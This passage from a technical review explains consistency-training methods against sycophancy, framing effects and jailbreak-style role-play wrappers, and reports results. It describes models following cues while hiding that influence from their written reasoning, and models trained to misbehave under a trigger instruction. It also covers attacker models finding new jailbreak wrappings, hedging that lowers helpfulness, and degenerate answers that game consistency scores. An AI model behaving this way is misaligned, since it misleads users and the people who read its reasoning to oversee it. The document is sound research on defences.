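δₜ = ln p_θ(yₜ | x_wrapped, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − ln p_θ₀(yₜ | x_clean, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with y drawn from p_θ( · | x_wrapped)

As in the BCT loss, θ is the weights being trained and θ₀ is the weights before training. But here the model being trained generates y from the wrapped prompt, so y changes as the model changes.

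Suppose the user has said that the answer is C, and the model replies with two tokens, the word "Answer" and a letter. With this cue in its prompt, the copy being trained gives C a probability of 0.6, A 0.3 and B 0.1. The frozen copy, with the clean prompt, gives C 0.1, A 0.8 and B 0.1.

| Reply | Token | In training, with the cue | Frozen, without the cue | δ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer C | Answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
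| Answer C | C | 0.6 | 0.1 | ln 6 ≈ 1.79 |
| Answer A | Answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Answer A | A | 0.3 | 0.8 | ln 0.375 ≈ −0.98 |

The penalty applies to the letter, where the cue had its effect. The average score over the letters that the copy in training would write is 0.6 × 1.79 + 0.3 × (−0.98) + 0.1 × 0 ≈ 0.78. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero only when the two copies give the same probabilities.

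The divergence is called "reverse" because it averages over answers from the copy being trained, while BCT's loss averages over answers from the original model. If the model could match the frozen copy perfectly, both losses would lead it to the same answer probabilities, but they correct different mistakes during training. BCT lowers the probability of C only as a side effect of raising the probability of the saved answer, whereas OPCT scores the reply "Answer C" directly each time the model writes it.

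For the sycophancy runs, Han and colleagues also added a discount of 0.9, so each token's score includes part of the scores of the tokens after it, and that part shrinks by a tenth with each token of distance. The word "Answer" in the first reply would then score 0.9 × 1.79 ≈ 1.61. In a long answer, an early phrase that leads toward the user's suggestion receives part of the penalty for the letter at the end.

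### OPCT against BCT-style training on sycophancy

Han and colleagues trained three open models that write out their reasoning before answering: Qwen3-8B, Nvidia's Nemotron-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They built 14,222 training pairs from 4,998 multiple-choice questions by attaching remarks in favour of different wrong options, and tested the models on 6,000 pairs from 2,000 other questions. They also ran a BCT-style baseline with one saved answer per question, generated without randomness and reused for every wrapped version.

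The sycophantic rate is the percentage of wrapped prompts on which the model picks the wrong answer the user suggested. The table also gives the BRR.

| Model | Sycophantic rate, before | BCT-style | OPCT | BRR, before | BCT-style | OPCT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.5 | 12.9 | 8.6 | 10.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| Nemotron-30B | 18.8 | 12.0 | 8.9 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10.9 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
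| Average | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

OPCT lowered the sycophantic rate from 15.4% to 8.1%, but this drop understates its effect, because the models choose the suggested option on 5% or 6% of questions even without a cue. By the BRR, OPCT removed about three quarters of the cue's effect, and the BCT-style baseline removed a little over two fifths. OPCT did better on all three models.

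The results are less favourable on the invariance rate, which is how often the model gives the same answer to the wrapped and clean prompts, whether or not that answer is right. On Qwen3-8B, OPCT raised the rate from 84.3% to 89.5%, while the baseline barely changed it. On Nemotron-30B, the baseline raised it from 78.4% to 86.0% and OPCT raised it to 86.7%, but the difference between the two methods is small enough to be chance. After OPCT, each model still changed its answer on 10% to 13% of questions when the user's remark was present, though most of those changes were not to the suggested option.

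Chua and colleagues had picked the user's suggestion at random, but here it was wrong in every training and test pair, so a model could have improved its score by learning to avoid the suggestion. The three models do not seem to have learned this, since their BRR stayed above zero and would probably have fallen below zero if they had.

Han and colleagues ran the same comparison on refusals, with 100 harmful requests and a role-play version of each as training data. On new requests wrapped in the same role-play style, the untrained models gave harmful answers 32% to 38% of the time. Both methods reduced this to between 0% and 4%, but they differed more when an attacker model searched for new ways to wrap requests against each trained model.

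### Losses in general ability

Fine-tuning a model to change one behaviour can make it worse at other tasks. Han and colleagues tested every trained model on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check were followed). After sycophancy training, the BCT-style version of gpt-oss-20b scored 15 to 35 points lower than the original on the three tests, while the OPCT version stayed within about 7 points of the original.

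Refusal training did more harm. Each cell below gives the score before training, after BCT and after OPCT, as percentages.

| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.9 / 39.4 / 43.4 | 89.2 / 87.6 / 88.6 | 84.3 / 45.3 / 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 / 16.7 / 37.9 | 80.8 / 57.4 / 59.2 | 84.1 / 76.9 / 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 62.6 / 3.5 / 57.6 | 90.6 / 6.8 / 88.4 | 74.1 / 10.2 / 62.1 |

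The phrase "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title is a fair description of gpt-oss-20b's results on science and mathematics, but not of Qwen3-8B's, which fell 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500 under OPCT. OPCT's losses were smaller than BCT's in most comparisons and about the same in the rest.

After BCT, gpt-oss-20b scored 3.5% on GPQA-Diamond, which suggests that it mostly stopped giving usable answers, either because it refused or because its output no longer had the expected form. Lost knowledge probably isn't the cause, since the questions have four options and blind guessing would score about 25%. Han and colleagues had a similar problem in the sycophancy experiment. Some of gpt-oss-20b's saved answers were missing the reasoning part, and training on them taught the model to skip its reasoning. They removed those examples and kept 12,266 pairs.

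The BCT baseline was also trained more harshly than necessary. Han and colleagues, unlike Chua and colleagues, don't mention adding instruction-following examples to protect general ability. In the refusal experiment, they also gave BCT a learning rate ten times OPCT's. The losses are good evidence that BCT can do serious damage when set up carelessly, but weaker evidence that frozen targets cause the damage.

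### What OPCT costs and what it assumes

OPCT has to generate new answers throughout training. With four answers per prompt, one pass over the sycophancy data required about 57,000 answers per model, and the frozen copy then had to score each one. The three OPCT runs took about 48 hours in total and cost about $50 on a rented training service. Six BCT-style runs took about 2.5 hours and cost about $9, including generating the saved answers. Per run, OPCT cost about 11 times as much. This is affordable for small models, but the ratio would matter more for a large one.

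The method also depends on the frozen copy behaving well on the reference prompt. Han and colleagues say that OPCT "does not introduce new knowledge". If the original model answers a clean question wrongly, the scores push the wrapped answer toward the same mistake, as BCT's targets do. In the sycophancy experiment, accuracy rose on wrapped prompts and hardly changed on clean ones. A developer can sometimes improve the frozen copy's behaviour by adding to the reference prompt, as Han and colleagues did with safety facts. If no available prompt gets the right behaviour from it, the training signal isn't useful.

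They compared OPCT only with other forms of consistency training, so it is an open question whether it beats DPO or reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

### Rewarding the rate at which a behaviour occurs

BCT and OPCT both discourage the model from mentioning the cue. BCT's saved answers never refer to it because they come from a prompt without it. OPCT's frozen copy also gets the prompt without the cue. If the model in training gives the words "the user thinks" a probability of 0.2 at some point and the frozen copy gives them 0.001, the penalty is ln 200 ≈ 5.3, about three times the penalty for choosing the wrong letter in the example above.

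This pressure is a problem for anyone who reads a model's written reasoning to find out why it gave an answer, because the model may stop mentioning the cue while still being influenced by it. Imran and colleagues call this obfuscation. They designed RMCT so that the reward depends only on the final choice.

For each question, RMCT takes a set of related prompts, such as the clean and wrapped versions, and samples N answers to each. A simple program, T, labels each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it doesn't. In their experiments, T checks whether the final answer is the option the cue points to. The rate p_x for prompt x is the share of its N answers with label 1, and p_ref is the rate on the reference prompt. Each answer y to a non-reference prompt then earns the reward

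r = −(p_x − p_ref) × (T(x, y) − p_x)

Suppose the model picks the cued option in 40% of its answers to the wrapped prompt and 5% of its answers to the clean one, a gap of 0.35. An answer that follows the cue gets a reward of −0.35 × (1 − 0.40) = −0.21. Any other answer gets −0.35 × (0 − 0.40) = +0.14. Across 100 answers to the wrapped prompt, 40 get −0.21 and 60 get +0.14, so the rewards sum to zero and only shift probability from answers that follow the cue to answers that don't.

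The rewards shrink as the rate falls toward the reference. At a rate of 20%, following the cue earns −0.12 and not following it earns +0.03. At 5%, both rewards are zero. If the model overshoots and picks the cued option only 2% of the time, the signs flip and following the cue earns about +0.03, so the reward also discourages the model from avoiding the user's suggestion too often.

The formula comes from minimizing the squared gap, ½(p_x − p_ref)². The gradient of p_x with respect to the weights is the average of (T − p_x) × ∇ln p_θ(y | x) over sampled answers, where ∇ln p_θ(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes answer y more likely. Multiplying this gradient by −(p_x − p_ref) gives the direction that lowers the squared gap. Reinforcement learning moves the weights along ∇ln p_θ(y | x) in proportion to the reward, so this reward moves them in the direction that lowers the squared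 gap.

The updates use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a standard algorithm that compares each answer's reward with those of the other answers in its group. GRPO normally also divides the rewards by their spread within the group. The spread here is proportional to the gap, so dividing by it would cancel the gap's size and leave only its direction. Imran and colleagues report that they normalize as usual. If that includes the division, a small, accidental gap would change the model about as much as a gap of 35 points.

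Gaps that arise by chance are one reason RMCT needs so many samples. With 128 answers, the typical error in a measured rate is about 4 points when the true rate is 40%, and about 2 points when it is 5%. With only four answers, the number OPCT used per prompt, a behaviour that occurs 5% of the time would not appear at all in about four cases out of five. OPCT can use fewer answers because it scores every token of each one.

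### The reference set and its target rate

The reference can be any subset of the related prompts, and a second choice determines how to combine their rates into one target. Suppose three wordings of a question produce some behaviour in 40%, 20% and 5% of answers:

| Reference set | Combined by | Target rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third wording only | not needed | 5% |
| All three wordings | mean | 21.7% |
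| All three wordings | minimum | 5% |

Imran and colleagues used the clean prompt as the single reference in all their experiments. The mean suits cases where no wording is a better reference than the others. The minimum suits a behaviour that is always unwanted, since the developer can aim for the lowest rate that any wording produces without knowing in advance which wording that will be. But the minimum is biased downward, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to lie below the true rate. Using it would therefore pull the rate down somewhat even if all the wordings already had equal rates.

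When the behaviour has more than two outcomes, such as a choice among four options or a score from 1 to 5, the developer computes the same reward for each outcome and adds the results. The developer can also add other terms, such as one that rewards the model for mentioning a cue it has noticed.

### Following a cue without mentioning it

Chua and colleagues had found weak evidence of the problem in 2024. They read 1,040 answers in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, the self-training control or the BCT model agreed with a cue. When the user had suggested an answer, the first two models each mentioned the suggestion 4% of the time, and the BCT model never did. If the 1,040 answers were spread evenly over models and kinds of cue, each percentage comes from about 40 answers, so 4% is only one or two answers. For most of the other kinds of cue, no model ever mentioned the cue.

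Imran and colleagues tested it properly on two open models that mention cues more often, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, with both models writing out their reasoning. The training cue was an argument for a wrong option, presented in the prompt as someone else's, with an instruction not to be biased by it. The training questions came from LogiQA and HellaSwag, two sets of reasoning questions, and the test questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set written by experts.

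For each test question they sampled one answer with the cue and one without, and kept the questions where the answer moved to the cued option when the cue was present. Among those, they counted how often the response contained any text that would make no sense without the cue. A fall in this rate after training means the model mentions the cue less often even when the cue appears to have swayed it.

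On the trained cue, both methods reduced the number of switches on both models, BCT more than RMCT. BCT also substantially reduced mentions of the cue on both models, and this carried over to kinds of cue not used in training. RMCT reduced mentions significantly only on gpt-oss-20b, and only for the trained cue. A second round of training with two kinds of cue gave similar results, though this time RMCT also reduced mentions somewhat.

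The controls used the same training method on two copies of the clean, uncued prompt. BCT's control mentioned cues about as often as the original model did, so the drop in mentions after BCT comes from pairing cued prompts with uncued answers.

Chance could explain part of the fall in mentions. A model's answers vary from run to run, and on questions this hard (neither model got more than about a quarter right), some answers will switch to the cued option by chance. The model has no influence to mention in those cases, and they make up a larger share of the remaining switches as training weakens the cue. Imran and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes chance switches with those caused by the cue. But on Llama's held-out cues, BCT and RMCT reduced switching by the same amount, so the share of chance switches should have risen equally. Only BCT reduced mentions significantly.

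The measure is also lenient, as Imran and colleagues point out. It counts any oblique reference to the cue, including a passing remark about the argument or a sentence that rejects the argument before the model adopts its conclusion. A reader who didn't know the cue would catch fewer of these cases. The practical loss from BCT is therefore harder to judge, because some of the mentions it removed may never have helped such a reader.

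RMCT's reward doesn't rule out obfuscation either. If nearly every sampled answer that mentions the cue also follows it, penalizing following the cue also penalizes mentioning it. Imran and colleagues suggest that such overlap is a general risk, and it could account for the fall on gpt-oss-20b's trained cue. Their comparison did not include OPCT, and Han and colleagues did not measure how often their models mention cues. In one example Han and colleagues print, gpt-oss-20b after OPCT still notes that the user wants an argument for D, then rejects D.

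### Fewer questions, more sampling

RMCT used 64 training questions and sampled 128 answers to each of a question's two wordings, 16,384 answers in all. BCT used 2,048 pairs plus 2,048 instruction-following examples, or 4,096 answers. In earlier tuning runs, BCT had needed at least 2,000 pairs to reduce cue-following significantly. RMCT used about a thirtieth as many questions as BCT and four times as many answers, so it suits a developer who has few good pairs of prompts and plenty of computing power.

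### Matching rates with worse answers

The RMCT reward depends only on how often the model picks the cued option. If the cue points to B and the model always answers D under both wordings, both rates are zero, so the gap and every reward are also zero. The reference rate comes from the model in training, so it changes as the model changes. In the experiments, a penalty for moving too far from the original model did the most to keep the model's clean answers from changing.

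Imran and colleagues offer an optional second reward, −(p_x − p_x⁽⁰⁾) × (T(x, y) − p_x), which ties the reference rate p_x to its value before training, p_x⁽⁰⁾. They left it off, reasoning that each cue pointed to a randomly chosen wrong option, so the clean prompt gave the model no way to single that option out. Accuracy on clean prompts did not fall significantly in their tests.

*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) later compared BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT by training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 questions with a suggested answer. The models answered with a letter and no reasoning. The paper measured how often a wrong suggestion made them switch to it on new questions that they got right without a cue. On Llama, RMCT removed nearly all of this switching and BCT removed the least. On Gemma, RMCT and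 BCT each removed at least three quarters, and ACT and AttCT about half. Prakhar Gupta also co-wrote the RMCT paper.

After RMCT, however, Gemma answered D on 54% of questions that had no cue, about twice the rate expected if its answers were spread evenly over four letters. A model that prefers D will rarely switch to a suggested A, B or C, so some of its apparent resistance may just reflect that preference. Its accuracy on clean questions still fell by no more than 5 points. Llama's result does not have this weakness, and RMCT kept a clear lead for Llama on other kinds of cue after Gupta and colleagues adjusted for letter preferences.

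## Framings that have no neutral version

BCT, ACT and OPCT all take their target from a clean prompt, but some framings have no clean version. A description of a disease programme has to mention lives saved or lives lost, and if it gives both, one has to come first. Two options also have to appear in some order, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that BCT has no unbiased prompt to copy from in that case.

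Copying answers between the two wordings doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a developer takes the model that picks the sure programme 90% of the time under the "saved" wording and 20% of the time under the "deaths" wording, and trains it on each wording with the answers it gave under the other. The loss is lowest when the two rates are swapped, which leaves the gap just as large in the opposite direction. If the developer instead trains each wording on an equal mix of both sets of answers, the two rates meet at 55%, but the only reason to choose 55% is that it is the midpoint.

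### What a symmetric penalty accepts

If training penalises the gap between a model's choices under two wordings, with neither wording as the reference, the model can reduce the penalty to zero in many ways, some of which ignore the question. The table below lists the sure programme first under both wordings.

| Behaviour | Sure, saved wording | Sure, deaths wording | Squared gap | Chance that two sampled answers agree |
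| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 90% | 20% | 0.49 | 26% |
| Always names the first option | 100% | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

These are called degenerate solutions because they achieve a low loss without doing the task. Comparing individual answers, as in the last column, catches the model that chooses at random, but not one that always names the first option.

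Swapping the order of the options exposes a model that always picks the first one, provided that the penalty compares the two orders. The model picks the sure programme every time it comes first and never when it comes second, a gap of 100 percentage points. If the developer only shuffles the order and averages within each wording, the model picks the sure programme half the time under both wordings, and the gap is zero.

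A model that always takes the sure programme, whatever the numbers, passes all of these checks. To prevent this, the training objective needs a term that depends on something besides whether the model's answers agree.

### A majority vote over many formats

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, replace the clean answer with the answer that most versions of the prompt produce. They worked with classification tasks, in which the model picks one of a few labels, and used between 4 and 15 prompt templates per data set. For each question, the method goes through these steps:

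1. The model scores every possible label under every template, and each template "votes" for its most probable label.
2. If more than half of the templates vote for the same label, that label becomes the training target. Otherwise the question adds nothing to the loss.
3. A cross-entropy term, the ordinary fine-tuning loss, raises the probability of the majority label under all the templates, including those that voted against it.
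4. An alignment term picks out the templates that chose the majority label by the widest margin, up to a fixed number. It pulls the remaining templates toward the average of this confident group and pulls the group's members toward one another.

Suppose a developer has five wordings of the outbreak problem, and the model picks the sure programme with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The sure programme wins the vote three to two. The cross-entropy term is the average negative natural log of the five probabilities, which is about 0.73.

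If the confident group is limited to two, it contains the wordings at 0.9 and 0.8, which average 0.85. The alignment term measures the KL divergence of each of the other three from that average. With two answer options, the wording at 0.6 contributes about 0.18, the one at 0.3 about 0.77, and the one at 0.2 about 1.05. The term therefore pulls a wording that disagrees toward the average much more strongly than one that agrees hesitantly. The method also gives this term more weight when the confident group is much surer of the majority label than the rest are.

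When all the templates already agree with high confidence, only the cross-entropy term and the mild pull within the group remain.

Hejabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 11 data sets covering tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the right ending for a story. They measured agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates give the same answer to the same question. If five templates split three to two, agreement is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. They also measured F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. The table shows the average change after training, in points.

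| Training | Agreement | F1 | Spread of F1 across templates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swarm distillation | −0.38 | +1.40 | −0.47 |
| Majority label only | +11.68 | +8.36 | −3.05 |
| Full method | +11.62 | +8.94 | −3.29 |

Swarm distillation, an earlier method, trains a model's answers under random pairs of templates toward each other, without a vote. Its target is in effect the average of the answers across all the templates, and agreement between templates stayed about the same after training.

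Nearly all of the gain came from the majority label. The alignment term added about half a point of F1 and nothing to average agreement. It raised agreement from 72% to 77% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on two of the three ANLI sets, which test inference between sentences. The full method also raised agreement by 14.21 points and F1 by 7.98 on Llama 3.2 3B. Some of the gain carried over to templates and data sets not used in training.

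The cross-entropy term rules out random choice, since it pushes the probability of one label toward 1. It offers less protection against a model that gives nearly everything the same label, because the vote across that model's templates will favor that label too. Hejabi and colleagues therefore report F1 alongside agreement. On WiC, where the task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the untrained Qwen model had an agreement of 85% and an F1 of only 11. After training, agreement was 87% and F1 was 10. One would expect roughly these scores from a model that nearly always gives the same answer, right or wrong.

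They also checked whether training had made the model's internal states alike for all questions. On four inference data sets, the states for questions with different correct labels stayed at least as far apart as before training, which is evidence against that.

A more basic limit is that the method skips true framing pairs when the model reverses its preference between the two wordings. If the model chooses one option under the "saved" wording and the other under the "deaths" wording, the vote is tied, so no label has a majority and the loss is zero.

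Adding wordings breaks the tie, but the developer then decides the outcome by choosing which ones to add. If the model follows the framing, three "saved" wordings and two "deaths" wordings give a majority for the sure programme, while two "saved" and three "deaths" wordings give a majority for the gamble. A majority among such loaded wordings mostly reflects how many of each kind there are. Hejabi and colleagues' templates differ in format and phrasing but weren't written to push toward one answer, so a majority among them is more likely to reflect the model's knowledge.

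### Choosing which side moves

A question asked in both English and Swahili has no neutral version either, because every version is in some language. Majority voting has been tried here too. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with a method that lets the developer set how far the model's answers in each language move.

The voting method, called CALM, asks a question in several languages and trains the model toward the most common answer. On Qwen2.5-14B, it raised a cross-language consistency score by 4.2 points, compared with 10.6 for Liu and colleagues' method. On Llama 3.1 8B, CALM lowered accuracy by 2.2 points in English and 5.0 points in the other languages. Liu and colleagues suspect that the weakest languages make the vote less reliable. Most of the models they tested do no better than chance in Swahili and Yoruba,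 so the votes from those languages are close to random.

Their own method starts from a frozen copy of the model. For a question x₁ in one language and its translation x₂, the ideal trained model has these answer probabilities, assuming perfect translation:

π(y | x₁) ∝ ρ(y | x₁) × ρ(y | x₂)^β₁

π(y | x₂) ∝ ρ(y | x₂) × ρ(y | x₁)^β₂

Here ρ is the frozen copy, y is an answer (translated where necessary), and ∝ means that the products are rescaled to sum to 1. The formula multiplies each language's original probabilities by the other language's probabilities raised to a power, and these powers, β₁ and β₂, are the strength parameters. When β₁ is close to zero, the answers to x₁ hardly change, and when it is large, they follow the answers to x₂. Liu and colleagues keep β₁ × β₂ = 1, so weakening the influence on one language strengthens the influence on the other.

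We can apply the same formula to the outbreak example, with the two wordings in place of the two languages. At equal strengths, the product is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the sure programme and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for the gamble. Rescaled to sum to 100%, these become 69% and 31% under both wordings.

| Pull on the saved wording | Pull on the deaths wording | Sure, saved wording | Sure, deaths wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
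| 1 | 1 | 69% | 69% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 0.1 | nearly 0% | 24% |

With unequal strengths, the reversal disappears but the two rates still differ. Liu and colleagues' definition of consistency allows this difference, because one set of probabilities can be sharper than the other as long as both rank the answers in the same order. By RMCT's measure, the second row would still have a gap of about 11 points.

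Finding the ideal probabilities by reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, so the main version of the method, direct consistency optimization (DCO), trains the model's scores directly toward the logarithm of the products above. DCO needs only translated questions with candidate answers, without labels showing which answers are correct.

Liu and colleagues tested three settings on English and Swahili with MMMLU, a translated version of MMLU. Before training, the consistency score was 49.4.

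| Pull on English | Pull on Swahili | English accuracy | Swahili accuracy | Consistency after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | −4.8 | +2.3 | 59.2 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −11.7 | +0.2 | 59.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | slightly up | +4.2 | 56.6 |

The setting with the highest consistency score did the most damage to English, so the score can't be used to decide which language's answers should change. The strengths partly controlled the direction of change. When English was the anchor, training changed 19% of the model's English answers and 54% of its Swahili answers. When Swahili was the anchor, training changed 34% of the English answers and 45% of the Swahili answers.

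A KL penalty for moving away from the frozen copy protects this method from degenerate solutions. Suppose the frozen copy gives one answer a probability of 95% under both wordings of a question. A model that chooses at random between two options incurs a penalty of about 0.83 per wording, while a model that keeps its original probabilities incurs none. A model that always names the first option incurs −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 whenever the frozen copy gave that option 5%. The penalty is much weaker on the outbreak question, where the frozen copy's answer changes with the wording. Random choice there incurs only about 0.73 for both wordings together. The protection therefore comes mainly from other questions, which the model already answered consistently.

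Anchoring on English made sense because the model's English answers were more often right. A choice between two programmes with equal expected results gives no such reason to trust one framing over the other. The strengths let a developer apply a decision about which framing to trust, but they don't help the developer decide. Liu and colleagues suggest using the same objective for paraphrases, where a developer would also have to decide which wording to trust.

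### Aiming between two slanted answers

If no neutral version exists, a developer can write two versions that lean in opposite directions and aim for a point between them. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for political topics. It addresses models that treat the two sides differently without stating an opinion, for example by adding caveats when asked to praise one side's cause but not the other's.

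The test has 50 pairs of topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. A model gets the same request about each topic in a pair, such as to argue that it is good. The two requests are different questions rather than rewordings of one, and the facts about the topics differ, but the model should treat both topics the same way. For the sentiment consistency score, a judge model reads both answers together and rates how differently they frame their topics. For the helpfulness consistency score, a judge rates how fully each answer does what the user asked.

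A model can score well on treating both sides alike by hedging every answer, but then it helps neither side. It can score well on helpfulness by enthusiastically arguing whatever it is asked to argue, and still slant its language differently for each side.

Political Consistency Training therefore uses two rewards in one reinforcement learning run, with about 500 prompts for each. The prompts come from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, filtered to topics with a clear left and right side in American politics.

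For the sentiment reward, the model answers an open request such as "Tell me about [topic]". Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, has already written two answers to the same request, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant. Gemini then rates the new answer on a scale from 1 to 5 between these two answers, where 3 is balanced. It also rates helpfulness from 0 to 2, and the reward is the product of two numbers looked up from these ratings.

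| Answer | Reward for balance | Reward for helpfulness | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced and helpful | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted and helpful | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but fence-sitting | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted and helpful | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying the two numbers guards against empty answers. If they were added, a balanced but useless answer would earn 4, as much as a helpful answer with a strong slant. Even with multiplication, a balanced answer that avoids taking a position earns slightly more than a helpful but strongly slanted one, so the sentiment reward alone still allows some hedging.

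The helpfulness reward covers that gap. Its prompts are requests to say how good or bad a position, policy or person is, for both sides of each topic. Scores range from −4 for a refusal to +2 for a direct and thoughtful reply.

Neither reward compares two of the model's answers. Training holds each answer to a fixed standard, and the two sides come out alike to the extent that both meet it. Phan and colleagues compare answers in pairs only when they test the model. The method therefore differs from consistency training that uses a loss on the gap between two prompts, because two answers that agree can still score poorly.

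Training raised Qwen3-14B's sentiment consistency from 20.9% to 61.5% and its helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, as scored by GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company than the training judge. Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the larger commercial models tested, scored 47.4% and 87.6%. The size of the sentiment gain depends on the judge. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as judge, the trained model reached only 45.2%, though it still scored higher than the other models.

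The test requests resemble the training requests, since both ask how good or bad something is. A public set of paired political requests is a better check because its templates are quite different. It measures whether a model helps both sides equally, and the model's score on it rose from 82% to 98% after training.

Phan and colleagues also tried instructions alone. Anthropic publishes a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that instructs its Claude models to be even-handed. Adding it to Claude Opus 4.7 raised sentiment consistency from 39.3% to 50.8% but lowered helpfulness consistency from 64.3% to 52.4%, so the average barely changed. This is an example of the hedging solution, and it would have looked like a success on a test that measured only sentiment.

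The method's neutrality depends on its anchors. If the left-wing answers that Gemini writes are more extreme than its right-wing ones, the midpoint between them is off-centre, and the trained model learns to treat that midpoint as balanced. Phan and colleagues checked the anchors of several models before choosing Gemini, but they have not tested anchors written by people.

A midpoint also suits an essay better than a choice. An essay about gun control can give fair weight to both sides, but there is no middle option between the sure programme and the gamble. Averaging the two produces a model that picks each about half the time, as a random chooser would.

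### Reducing framing effects without training

Two recent methods reduce framing effects without changing the model's weights, and they must run every time the model answers a question.

VALIGN, introduced in *Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026), adds an instruction to the prompt and edits the model's activations as it reads. The instruction tells the model to step back from urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and to let its core values guide it. VALIGN then adds a direction to the activations at one layer. Hwang and colleagues extracted this direction by asking the model what values it bases its decisions on. Finally, VALIGN removes the four directions along which vivid or time-related wording shifts the activations most.

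The test scenarios come from FRAGILE, a benchmark that Hwang and colleagues built from medical triage, US Supreme Court cases, moral dilemmas and conflicts between personal roles. Each scenario has two options. The researchers reworded each one to favour the option the model had not chosen, by hinting at a value, describing consequences as immediate or distant, or using more vivid language. The flip rate is the percentage of cases in which the model's choice changed.

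| Model | No intervention | Prompt asking for objectivity | VALIGN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6 | 50.7 | 13.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9 | 52.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.3 | 53.1 | 21.1 |

VALIGN roughly halved the flips on Llama and cut them by a third on Qwen, but reduced them only slightly on Mistral. Before VALIGN, vivid wording had the weakest effect. On Llama it changed 17.4% of choices, about as many as a plain paraphrase did (18.5%), and VALIGN reduced that to 13.4%.

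The prompt asking for objectivity appears to make framing effects far worse, but choosing at random between two options would also give a flip rate near 50%. The prompt may have made the model's choices more random instead of more sensitive to wording. The flip rate can also be misleadingly low, because a model that always picked the first option would score zero as long as the order stayed the same.

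*DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) uses only prompts. The model answers a question, rewrites the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. This takes four model calls per question. Like the training methods above, DeFrame uses two opposite framings and doesn't need a neutral one.

Lim and colleagues tested eight open models on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes that ask, for example, which of two people behaved badly when the text doesn't say. They compared the bias in answers to negatively and positively worded questions. DeFrame reduced the difference by 92% on average, and the bias by 93%. Simpler prompts that told the model to be fair also lowered the bias, but on two other tests they often left the difference between framings in place or made it worse.

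The BBQ result has a weakness similar to that of the symmetric penalty. Lim and colleagues used only questions that the text doesn't give enough information to answer, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that replied "unknown" to everything would show no bias and no difference between framings.

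## How far the effect reaches beyond the trained cues

Nobody can train a model on every wording users will produce, so the value of consistency training depends on how it affects prompts unlike the training pairs. Researchers have tested this on prompts that differ from the training pairs by varying amounts. The closest tests keep the same kind of cue but change its wording or contents. Others use a different kind of cue, such as a misleading example instead of a user's guess, or change the prompt's structure by reordering the options or adding conversation turns. A few check whether training against one failure also reduces another. For framing, the most important test is a choice between options with no correct answer, which is also the furthest from the training data.

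### New wordings and new contents

Gautam and colleagues tested reworded cues on models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They fine-tuned three models on narrow sets of harmful answers, with a standing instruction in each prompt that described the bad behaviour. The models then behaved well without the instruction and badly with it, so it worked as a cue. Next, they applied BCT, using each model's answers without the instruction as targets for prompts that contained it. The share of answers that a judge model rated as misaligned fell to nearly zero. It also fell when they paraphrased the instruction or hinted at it. Each test run had only 40 answers, so a single run could easily contain no misaligned answers even if the true rate were a few percent.

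Han and colleagues tested each model trained with OPCT by having a second model search for new wordings that would get it to give harmful answers. The search succeeded on about 1% of new requests or fewer, compared with 97% for models without OPCT training.

The paper's figures for the BCT baseline are inconsistent. In the abstract, BCT withstood the search on 87% of requests, but in the introduction, the search broke 87% of them. In the results section, the search broke 5% on average, with 12% on the weakest model, 4% on another and roughly the same as OPCT on the third. These last figures are consistent with each other, so the results section is probably right, which would make OPCT's average advantage over BCT a few percentage points.

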